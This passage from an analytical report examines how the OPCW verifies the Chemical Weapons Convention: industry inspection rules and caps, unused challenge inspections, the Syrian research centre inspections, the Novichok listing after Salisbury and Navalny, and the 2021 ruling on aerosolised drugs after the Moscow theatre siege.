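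The change was also narrow, because it names only one toxin, saxitoxin, and left in place the rule that a country receiving a Schedule 1 chemical may not pass it on to a third country. That rule could still hamper a company that imports saxitoxin and wants to export test kits containing it. The OPCW's own work also depends on moving the toxin between laboratories. It recently ran a trial in which 28 laboratories analysed samples for saxitoxin, and reported that 23 got the top score.

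### What inspectors check, and where they go

At a Schedule 2 site, the inspection team checks that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, that production matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a banned use. Inspectors can follow the material from the delivery area through the pipes and vessels to storage and waste. They have access to records "as appropriate" and can take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

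Checks are lighter at Schedule 3 sites and the other plants. The team looks mainly for Schedule 1 chemicals and compares the site's activities with its declaration. It sees records only if the host agrees that they would help, and it may send samples to an outside laboratory only with the host's consent. After Al Hakam, the need for consent to see records looks like a weakness.

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection by risk, based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily the plant could switch to making poisons. It selects Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants by a weighted random draw, partly to spread inspections fairly between regions. The treaty caps the number of these random inspections a country can receive each year at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in the two classes, or 20 if that is lower.

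20 sites: 3 + (5% × 20) = 4 visits, or 20% of sites

1,000 sites: 3 + (5% × 1,000) = 53, reduced to 20 visits, or 2% of sites

A plant in a country with a large chemical industry is therefore much less likely to be inspected than a similar plant in a country with a small one. The cap still allows many inspections over time. In 2024 the OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

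The same year's report on the convention (OPCW, 2025) records 200 industry inspections, each at a different site. The last column of the table shows inspector-days per inspection.

| Type of site, 2024 | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Other plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 |
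| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 11.1 |

The other plants received more than two-thirds of the visits but took up only about half of the inspectors' time. According to the American Chemical Society, there were more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in June 2014, and inspectors had visited over 2,000 of them.

5,000 sites ÷ 200 inspections a year = 25 years between visits to an average site

This figure is rough, because the count of sites is old and includes some too small for inspection. It is close to the 28 years that the draft biological protocol would have allowed. But sites are chosen by risk, so those posing the most risk are inspected more often than the average. If each of the 24 states planning Schedule 1 production had one such facility, 11 inspections a year would cover each facility about every two years.

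The number of industry inspections is now rising. In their budget decision, the members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India wanted the higher number sooner, and pointed out in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 a year had been normal before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Inspectors also need states to file their declarations on time. By March 2026, 90 states with something to report had filed for 2024, but the OPCW noted that 21 of them had missed the deadline; Kuwait filed a year late.

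### Why industry accepted it

Chemical companies had a reason to want their governments to join the chemical convention. Since 2000, it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so a country that stays out cuts its exporters of these chemicals off from most of the world. The main American chemical trade association campaigned for the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Drug and biotechnology companies, by contrast, had little to gain from inspections under the biological protocol, and they resisted it.

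The rules also limit the burden on companies. The thresholds exempt small producers altogether. A Schedule 3 plant reports its output only in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, which reveals little to competitors. No site in the three industrial classes can receive more than two routine inspections a year.

Managed access lets the host of an inspection keep sensitive information from inspectors. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X* lists what a host may do, including clearing papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host can also ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them, and can restrict chemical analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn whether the plant has made sarin without learning the formula of its new pesticide. In return, the host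 must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the inspectors' concern.

Kelly found that managed access in Russia worked only when the host cooperated. The record in the chemical industry is better. *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) reports that national officials at a NATO workshop in September 2002 said the treaty's confidentiality procedures had worked. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that the organisers of trial inspections at British government sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also found that a host who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious.

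### Unlisted chemicals, flexible plants and American law

The treaty's ban covers unlisted poisons, but the inspectors' instructions centre on the schedules. If a host restricts sample analysis to scheduled chemicals, the instrument will not report an unlisted nerve agent, so a restriction that protects trade secrets can also hide a new weapon. The members could reduce the gap by updating the schedules, but they did not do so until 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Chlorine is also unscheduled, and because it is not an organic chemical, a plant that makes only chlorine does not count among the "other" plants.

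Participants in the 2002 workshop also worried about small and adaptable plants. Pearson reported that highly flexible multipurpose plants were spreading worldwide, and named pharmaceutical plants and the miniaturisation of equipment among the risks to the inspection system. The group asked whether 24 hours was long enough for a useful inspection. These concerns are more than 20 years old, but the inspection thresholds still justify them. A plant that makes 150 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical gets no routine inspections, although it could have the capacity to make many times the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that the treaty allows a whole country.

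The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but the US Congress added its own limits on inspections in the law that put the treaty into effect, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a laboratory abroad. If a site's owner refuses entry, officials need a warrant.

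The warrant rule is consistent with the treaty, which lets a host country take account of its constitutional rules on searches. The ban on exporting samples is partly consistent, since a host can already refuse outside analysis at Schedule 3 and other plants. The ban does more harm in a serious dispute, where other governments would want a result from a laboratory outside the accused country. The president's veto is the hardest to defend. The treaty lets a host protect national security by managing inspectors' access, for example by covering a machine, but not by barring them from the site. Any other government could cite the American law as a precedent for refusing an inspection.

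### The case for leaving laboratories alone

Many of these gaps are less troubling if routine inspection was meant to stop countries from building arsenals. Eight states have declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons to the OPCW. No government could make a stockpile like that in university laboratories. It would need large plants and a steady supply of ingredients, which the thresholds are set to catch. Inspecting every laboratory that handles a few grams would use up inspectors' time and annoy researchers, while adding little protection against chemical warfare on a battlefield.

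This argument is a good defence of the 100-gram rule as it applies to armies. It is weaker for other threats, because someone who wants to poison one person, or a crowd in a station, does not need a factory. It also does not justify the 200-tonne threshold, since a plant well below that size could still supply an army.

The defence also depends on another way of dealing with hidden sites, because a government with a secret factory will not declare it. The drafters left those sites to challenge inspections, which Tucker calls a "safety net" for undeclared facilities.

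### The inspection that nobody has requested

Once a member asks for a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. This rule favours the accuser more than the draft biological protocol's rule for investigating a suspect facility did.

The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

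12 hours + 108 hours = 120 hours, or five days

To prevent a clean-up during that time, the host must record the vehicles leaving the site, and once the inspectors arrive, they can check outgoing vehicles. But they are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so staff could carry away documents or small samples. Once inside, the team has 84 hours. Tucker thought the team was unlikely to find filled weapons but might find a pattern of discrepancies, as UNSCOM eventually did at Al Hakam.

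According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither requested an inspection. The legal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in Syria in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

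Tucker suggests several reasons for this reluctance. A government has to weigh the politics of an open accusation, and may fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. It also has to protect its intelligence sources, which is difficult because the treaty requires a request to include the information behind the suspicion. That information could endanger an informant inside a secret plant once the accused government read it.

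The accuser also risks finding nothing, even if its suspicion is correct. If inspectors left after 84 hours without evidence, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. A government can avoid that risk by asking the Executive Council for clarification, a milder procedure under the same article of the treaty. If the answer does not satisfy the government within 60 days, it can ask for a special meeting of all the members.

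In 2002, after only five years without a request for a challenge inspection, Tucker reported fears among officials and analysts that these inspections would lose their deterrent effect unless someone used them soon. Each further year without a request has made a first one seem a more serious step. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and several countries have held trial inspections on their own territory, but the host had agreed to take part in every trial.

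## Syria: inspecting a state research centre

OPCW inspectors repeatedly entered Syrian research laboratories, although no government requested a challenge inspection of Syria. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered them to inspect two branches of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre twice a year and to take samples. At one branch they found a chemical whose presence Syria did not adequately explain. They did not find the bombs and rockets that the government was hiding elsewhere. Inspectors reached those only in 2026, more than a year after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

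### The centre and the 2013 declaration

The centre was a government agency with several sites in and around Damascus, including Barzah and Jamraya. Officially it did civilian science. After American missiles hit Barzah in April 2018, staff told reporters that they had been working on medicines. According to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, the centre did chemical weapons research "among other things". Outsiders did not know how it divided its buildings and staff between civilian and weapons work. A chemist there could have had a civilian reason to keep much of what a weapons laboratory needs.

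Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites (Al-Bab, 2025). An international operation then removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

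All this covered only what Syria had admitted to having. From 2014, a Declaration Assessment Team at the OPCW questioned Syria about gaps in its account, and the research centre became one of the main subjects. The treaty requires states to declare laboratories used mainly to develop chemical weapons. That rule is hard to apply to a centre that also does other work, because a government can say that weapons research was never the main use of a particular building. The OPCW reported that Syria declared "certain parts" of the centre in a letter of 13 October 2016, three years after joining the treaty. This implied that the other parts had no weapons role, which outsiders could not check without going inside.

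The OPCW received more documents in November 2017 and analysed them early the next year. McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, written for SIPRI, records that questions about the centre's weapons work remained after that.

### The order to inspect Barzah and Jamraya

The Executive Council was in session when Syria sent its letter. It suspended the session the next day and resumed on 11 November, according to OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016). By then it had a draft from Spain responding to a joint OPCW and UN investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected to the draft, so the members voted on it instead of adopting it by consensus. The draft needed the support of two-thirds of the Council. An AFP story carried by Solar Daily reports 28 votes in favour, 4 against (China, Iran, Russia and Sudan) and 9 abstentions.

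28 + 4 + 9 = 41 members

41 × 2/3 = 27.3, so 28 votes needed

The decision passed with exactly the number of votes it needed. A challenge inspection would have been easier to get through the Council, because opponents would have needed 31 of the 41 votes to block it. But it would have been a single short visit, and the Council wanted repeated inspections.

The order gave inspectors "full and unfettered access to all buildings" at both sites, on dates they chose, as the OPCW described in its report on the first inspections. It also provided for sampling and analysis, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Executive Council Decision EC-83/DEC.5* (2017). These terms were much stronger than those for ordinary chemical plants.

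### A trace at Barzah

The inspectors visited Barzah and Jamraya in late 2018 and saw construction at both. Syria had an innocent reason to build at Barzah after the missile strike, but construction can also remove traces. The OPCW only "advised" Syria to report the nature and scope of any such work before starting it, which left Syria free to keep building.

One sample from Barzah contained a Schedule 2 chemical. According to the laboratory reports that Al-Bab quotes, this chemical "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of another scheduled chemical, so it might have been what remained after something more dangerous reacted with water.

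The trace proved little by itself, since a laboratory may lawfully hold a small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical without declaring it. The chemical might also have been left over from work that Syria had already admitted. But Syria had to choose one explanation and support it with details the inspectors could check, such as where the chemical came from, who had used it and why.

In September 2020, nearly two years after the inspection, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that Syria had still not supplied enough technical information or explanation for the OPCW to close the issue, according to L'Osservatorio's *Issues on Syria's chemical weapons programme must be resolved* (2020).

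Canada's envoy, Sabine Nolke, had gone further in July 2019, when she told the Executive Council that there was "growing evidence of deliberately false declarations by Syria" and an "alarming likelihood" that it still had Schedule 1 chemicals, Israel Hayom (2019) reported. The Barzah sample could not support all of that, but Nolke also relied on reports that Syria had destroyed equipment and munitions that the OPCW had set aside for further assessment. If those reports were right, the destruction was probably better evidence than the sample, since a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to keep the items.

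A sample from September 2020 was harder to explain. It came from a different site, a declared former chemical weapons facility, and contained a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing there. The agent was in large storage containers, which are harder to attribute to research than a trace in a laboratory would be. Nakamitsu said its presence in them "may imply undeclared production activities", according to Rudaw's *Watchdog reports undeclared ‘chemical warfare agent’ at Syrian site*.

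### Twenty open issues, then nineteen

According to Al-Bab (2021), Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021 as investigators made new discoveries, and 20 issues were still open. In May 2026 the OPCW counted 26 issues raised since 2014, of which Syria had resolved 7.

26 − 7 = 19 still open

In almost five years, the number of open issues had fallen by one, to 19. The count is a crude measure because an issue may concern anything from a few papers to a missing stockpile. The OPCW called the remaining issues a serious concern because they involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that nobody had verified.

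Some of the evidence disappeared while the two sides argued. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit an underground site a month earlier. Syria had declared the site as a former production facility, and it was the subject of one of the open issues. Syria said the strikes had also destroyed two gas cylinders, crucial evidence in the investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in the town of Douma in 2018. The OPCW wrote three letters asking for more information about the damage and got no answer. The strikes may well have happened as Syria described, but only Syria could show what they had destroyed.

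### How Syria lost its vote

The most damaging evidence against Syria's declaration came from the battlefield. In 2020 an OPCW investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reported that the Executive Council reasoned that "by direct implication" Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons. A government that drops a chemical bomb three years after giving up its last declared weapon must have kept or made another, so proving this doesn't require a laboratory sample.

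In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every open issue. The declaration of remaining weapons had to cover sarin and its ingredients, along with any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". That phrase applies the general-purpose criterion. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine for its waterworks, so complying would have meant declaring which cylinders it intended to use as weapons.

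Syria completed none of the steps. In April 2021 the members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote, which AFP (2026) calls unprecedented. The suspension was a political penalty and gave inspectors no additional access to buildings.

According to L'Orient Today, Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons. Russia also opposed letting the OPCW name the perpetrators of attacks, arguing that this was a matter for the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia had a fair point that OPCW members were voting on matters they had usually settled by consensus, and the 2016 order passed by the narrowest possible margin. But this procedural objection did not explain the chemical at Barzah or the agent in the storage containers.

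### What Syria's new government opened up

The new authorities let the inspectors return within months of Assad's fall. On two trips in March and April 2025, OPCW teams visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including key facilities of the research centre, where they met the new director-general. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) quotes Nakamitsu as saying the interim authorities gave "all necessary support".

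By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in the first 14 months of visits, inspectors went to more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They thought Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations. Deteriorated, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after the site was reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

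The inspectors had to leave on 17 March 2026 because of the war between Iran and the American and Israeli forces, and returned that spring. In May they visited undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria, where they found dozens of chemical munitions and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article by the Syrian state news agency, reports that some of the aerial bombs were of the type used in the 2017 attacks at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. These matches are hard to reconcile with the old government's claim to have declared everything, though they do not prove who fired a particular rocket.

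In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. In early November, its inspectors identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

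At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the finds and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Inspectors have not yet visited most of the 100 suspected sites. Even if every location they had visited by May 2026 was one of the 100, they would need years to reach the rest at the same pace.

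100 − 20 = 80 sites left

80 ÷ 20 × 14 months = 56 months

The OPCW and the Syrian government have since agreed to work faster.

### Why the laboratory visits missed the bombs

The 2016 order covered two research sites near Damascus, but the munitions turned up on the coast and in the centre of the country, so even a complete search of Barzah would not have found them. The government also had little reason to keep chemical bombs in a laboratory that it expected inspectors to visit every six months, because a chemical bomb, filled or empty, has no civilian explanation, unlike a flask of a Schedule 2 chemical.

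The visits were still useful because inspectors found a physical trace that did not fit what Syria had told the OPCW, and Syria's failure to explain it helped keep the case open. UNSCOM's 1994 team had cleared Al Hakam after finding nothing wrong there, whereas the OPCW kept reporting, correctly as it turned out, that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. But the inspectors could show only that Syria's account was wrong somewhere, and they needed Syria's help to learn the truth.

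The progress since 2024 came from officials' cooperation rather than stronger inspection rights, since inspectors already had the right to enter every building at Barzah and Jamraya. By June 2026 the new government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and the programme's former experts were giving interviews. Inspectors got most of these documents and interviews only after the government that had kept the programme secret was gone. People and documents had also mattered more than samples in exposing the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

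### Restoring Syria's rights

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the OPCW's Director-General reported that it had completed all three steps from 2020. In November 2025, the members loosened this condition by letting the Executive Council consider "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. By May 2026, Syria had completed none of the three steps. The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026.

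The original test may have been impossible for the new government to pass. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said he did not believe that "we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). He partly blamed Israeli airstrikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stockpiles to keep them from what its foreign minister called "radicals", and the bombing probably destroyed records and residues along with the weapons. Holding the new government to the original test would have punished it for its predecessor's secrets, which it might never be able to recover. The drawback of relaxing the test is that Syria regained its vote before giving a full account. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, pointed out that 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved.

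## Russia: nerve agents, knockout gas and the limits of permitted research

By 2018 Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons under the OPCW's supervision. Later disputes have concerned laboratory-scale amounts and two purposes that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. One is research, which lets a state institute study nerve agents. The other is law enforcement, which is relevant to Russia's use of a knockout drug to end a theatre siege in 2002. The treaty's members have since narrowed both exemptions by adding a group of nerve agents to the treaty's lists in 2019 and voting in 2021 on what law enforcement covers.

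### A nerve agent that no list named

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in a programme called Foliant. Former weapons scientists say the work began at the Shikhany branch of the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology (GosNIIOKhT) in the 1970s (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). Russia denies ever researching or making the agents.

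According to some accounts, the chemists passed off their work as pesticide research. This is plausible because many insecticides and nerve agents are chemically related, but the accounts rest largely on insiders' memories. The Soviet Union also had less legal need for a cover story here than at Biopreparat, its civilian front for biological weapons. No treaty in force banned making chemical weapons until 1997, so a pesticide story would have served mainly to mislead foreign intelligence.

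Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme, told the Moscow press about it in 1992, a few months before governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case. The arrest made his story more believable because it implied that the programme existed. He published the agents' chemical structures only later, in a book that Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009.

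Western governments knew of the Novichok agents by the 1990s but did not ask the treaty's negotiators to list them. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the governments wanted to protect their intelligence sources and feared that publicity would help others make the poisons. In Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, Koblentz adds that they worried about having to regulate the ingredients, at some cost to the chemical industry. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 without Novichok on Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals.

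The treaty's general-purpose criterion still banned Novichok as a weapon. It allowed a laboratory to hold a small sample for testing antidotes, but not an intelligence service to hold the same sample for killing a defector. Because the agents were on no schedule, however, a laboratory did not have to declare how much it made.

The secrecy was harder to defend once Mirzayanov's book was on sale than it had been in 1993, because anyone could then read the agents' structures. The members still waited another nine years before they considered listing the agents, and did so only after somebody had used one in an English city.

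### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 in Salisbury, an attacker used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had defected to Britain, and his daughter. Both survived. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent and died nine days after falling ill.

Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons development dating from the 1970s. Members must declare any site used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons, so this second charge did not depend on the schedules. Russia called the accusations unfounded and told Britain to use the treaty's clarification procedure, in which one member formally asks another to explain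 itself. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help instead (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

An OPCW team collected its own samples in England, and several laboratories working independently found the chemical that Britain had reported. The OPCW's report did not call it Novichok, and the team had no mandate to say who had used it. Britain attributed the attack to Russia and charged two Russian intelligence officers. A public inquiry into Sturgess's death later found that President Putin had personally ordered the Salisbury operation, according to the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*.

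Russia never defended the poisoning as permitted research, and no government could have. The research exemption mattered earlier, because it lets an institute that studies nerve agents for protective purposes lawfully employ the chemists, own the equipment and keep small samples. That is almost everything an intelligence service needs to obtain a poison.

### What the 2019 listing changed

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. That November Russia made a rival proposal to add five groups of chemicals. Two overlapped with the Western list, a third was another Novichok agent, and a fourth consisted of compounds the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War but never adopted. Members doubted whether the fifth group met the criteria for Schedule 1.

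The Executive Council backed the Western proposal in January 2019 and turned down the Russian one in February. According to CBW Events, Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the members. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) notes that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

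Russia had therefore helped to list agents that it says it never made. Costanzi and Koblentz call the outcome a victory for diplomacy, and it was a rare agreement at a time when members were arguing over Syria. Russia may also have given up little by agreeing. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, it had announced that it would demolish the Shikhany centre. The new listing did not require states to declare sites they had dismantled before it took effect on 7 June 2020. The older duty to declare weapons development sites still applied, but Britain said Russia had already ignored it.

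Using these agents as poisons was already illegal, but the listing brought them under the stricter Schedule 1 rules on purposes and quantities. Sites that already made them had to be declared within 30 days, according to SIPRI, and were then to be inspected.

The OPCW also added the agents to the database that its inspectors use to identify samples. This was probably the most useful practical change, because it let inspectors detect Novichok even where the host limited their analysis to scheduled chemicals.

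The listing left the 100-gram exemption for research and medical laboratories in place. An assassin needs far less than that, so the listing was better suited to detecting production for an army than the source of the poison used in Salisbury.

### An agent just outside the new list

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia.

7 June to 20 August 2020 = 74 days after the listing took effect

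Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reported that German, French and Swedish laboratories had found a nerve agent and that the OPCW confirmed their conclusion on 6 October. The poison resembled the newly listed Novichok agents but was not one of them. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, it apparently belonged to a branch of the family that the listing had mostly left out. Costanzi and Koblentz had pointed out this gap in April, four months before the poisoning, and urged members to list whole families instead of a single compound.

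No public evidence shows that the poisoners picked an unlisted agent on purpose, and they would have gained little by doing so. The general-purpose criterion banned listed and unlisted agents alike, and a listed agent from a small undeclared laboratory would have been just as hard for inspectors to find. The agent's absence from the lists was more of a problem for customs officers and inspectors, who work from them.

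In 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under the clarification procedure, which Russia had recommended to Britain three years earlier. The US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* says that Russia failed to answer the questions in substance, and that the 45 countries sent a second note in November. The procedure lets a member ask questions, but an accused state can reply without explaining anything.

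### The toxin in Navalny's samples

Navalny recovered in Germany, returned to Russia and went to prison. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024, and Russia said the causes were natural. Two years later, the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026) announced that samples from him contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. It said that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia and that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. It also argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because he died in custody.

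The finding of the toxin is stated more firmly than the cause of death, but it requires more trust than the Salisbury finding did. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that national laboratories analysed samples smuggled out of Russia. In Salisbury, OPCW staff collected the samples themselves at Britain's invitation, which nobody could do in a Russian prison without Russia's help. However, five governments endorsed the finding, and it is hard to imagine an innocent way for a frog toxin to reach a prisoner in the Arctic.

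Russia dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" in a note to the OPCW. It also argued that the OPCW could not consider the matter because epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reported. But the treaty's ban is not limited to the chemicals listed in its schedules. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Epibatidine fits that definition whether it is taken from a frog or made in a laboratory. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally come under the treaty, though he thought epibatidine unsuitable for a battlefield.

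Epibatidine is also a toxin, so the Biological Weapons Convention covers it. The five governments said Russia had breached both treaties but took the case only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains that they chose the OPCW because it has investigators, whereas a complaint under the biological convention goes to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. According to the article, published that March, it was unclear whether the five had invoked either of the formal routes to an OPCW investigation.

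A state could lawfully hold the toxin epibatidine for medical research or to develop an antidote, so possessing it would not have been illegal in itself. Chemists in several countries have studied it because it is a strong painkiller.

### Sanctions on researchers

On 6 July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russians and two institutes that it linked to Novichok and epibatidine. Three days earlier, the European Union had sanctioned six Russians over epibatidine, according to *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, 2026).

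Britain's targets included the director of GosNIIOKhT, an institute it had already sanctioned in October 2020. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* says that he co-authored a paper on testing epibatidine that focused on its toxic qualities, and that two scientists at another institute, SC Signal, researched Novichok. Britain also targeted the State Research Institute of Military Medicine in St Petersburg.

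A published paper on a toxin's effects is weak evidence of a crime. A doctor designing a treatment would need the same data, and one would expect military medicine to include protective research. The paper matters more in combination with other facts. It shows that the head of the institute where Novichok reportedly originated had worked on a rare toxin. Five governments later found that toxin in the body of a man the Russian state had already been accused of poisoning. UNSCOM built its case against Iraq's animal-feed plant similarly, by combining facts that each had an innocent explanation.

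The legal standard was also low. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) bases each listing on "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement, and for most of the scientists it gives only a job title and a link to an institute. A government can freeze assets on such grounds because it does not have to prove its case to the accused state or get inspectors into a laboratory. But outsiders cannot tell from the notice which of these people made a weapon and which did protective work in the same building.

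### The Moscow theatre siege

The law-enforcement exemption came under scrutiny in October 2002, when militants held hundreds of hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Russian special forces released an aerosol of drugs that act on the central nervous system, then stormed the building. Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* attributes 125 deaths to the drugs and calls the operation the only large-scale use of such chemicals up to 2021. The US State Department counts 129 dead hostages, some of whom may have died of other causes.

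Russian officials said at the time that the gas sprayed on several hundred people was based on fentanyl, an opioid that surgeons use as an anaesthetic, but did not give its exact composition. Outsiders learned more ten years later, in 2012, when British government chemists reported traces of two fentanyl-type drugs on survivors' clothing and in one survivor's urine. The treaty requires each member to name the chemicals it holds for riot control, such as tear gas, but its disclosure rule was weaker for these more dangerous drugs because they do not meet its definition of a riot control agent.

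Whether the operation was lawful depended on how one reads Article II, which permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". On a broad reading, riot control is just one example of law enforcement, so police may also use other chemicals, such as a drug to end a siege. The narrow reading allows police to release only riot control agents, whose irritating or disabling effects soon wear off. The broad reading fits the wording better, since the drafters could have written only "riot control". But it lets a government stock potent drugs and practise dispersing them, as long as it says they are for the police.

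Even under the broad reading, a chemical's type and quantity must suit its permitted purpose. A chemical for rescuing hostages should be of a type that they usually survive, and one that kills more than a hundred of them is poorly suited to that purpose. Russia could reply that the militants might have killed everyone in the building. That argument is a better defence of a desperate decision to use the drugs that night than of keeping them ready for future use.

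The treaty's members held their first review conference in April 2003, six months after the siege. Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, wrote that the conference "failed to face up to" the threat from supposedly non-lethal agents. The members reached no agreement on these agents until 2021.

### The 2021 decision and the case against it

On 1 December 2021, OPCW members decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) justifies this with a finding by the organisation's science advisers that these drugs can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the user needs it to work fast. Nobody can adjust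 the dose for each member of a theatre audience as a surgeon does for a patient.

The United States had also pushed for the decision because it suspected some countries of hiding offensive work behind the law-enforcement exemption, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The US compliance report names Iran and Russia. This is the clearest American claim that a government used a permitted purpose under the chemical convention as cover, but the siege shows only that Russia had such drugs and was willing to use them on its own territory.

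Fifty-two countries sponsored the text. The vote was 85 to 10, with China and Russia among those against, and 33 abstentions.

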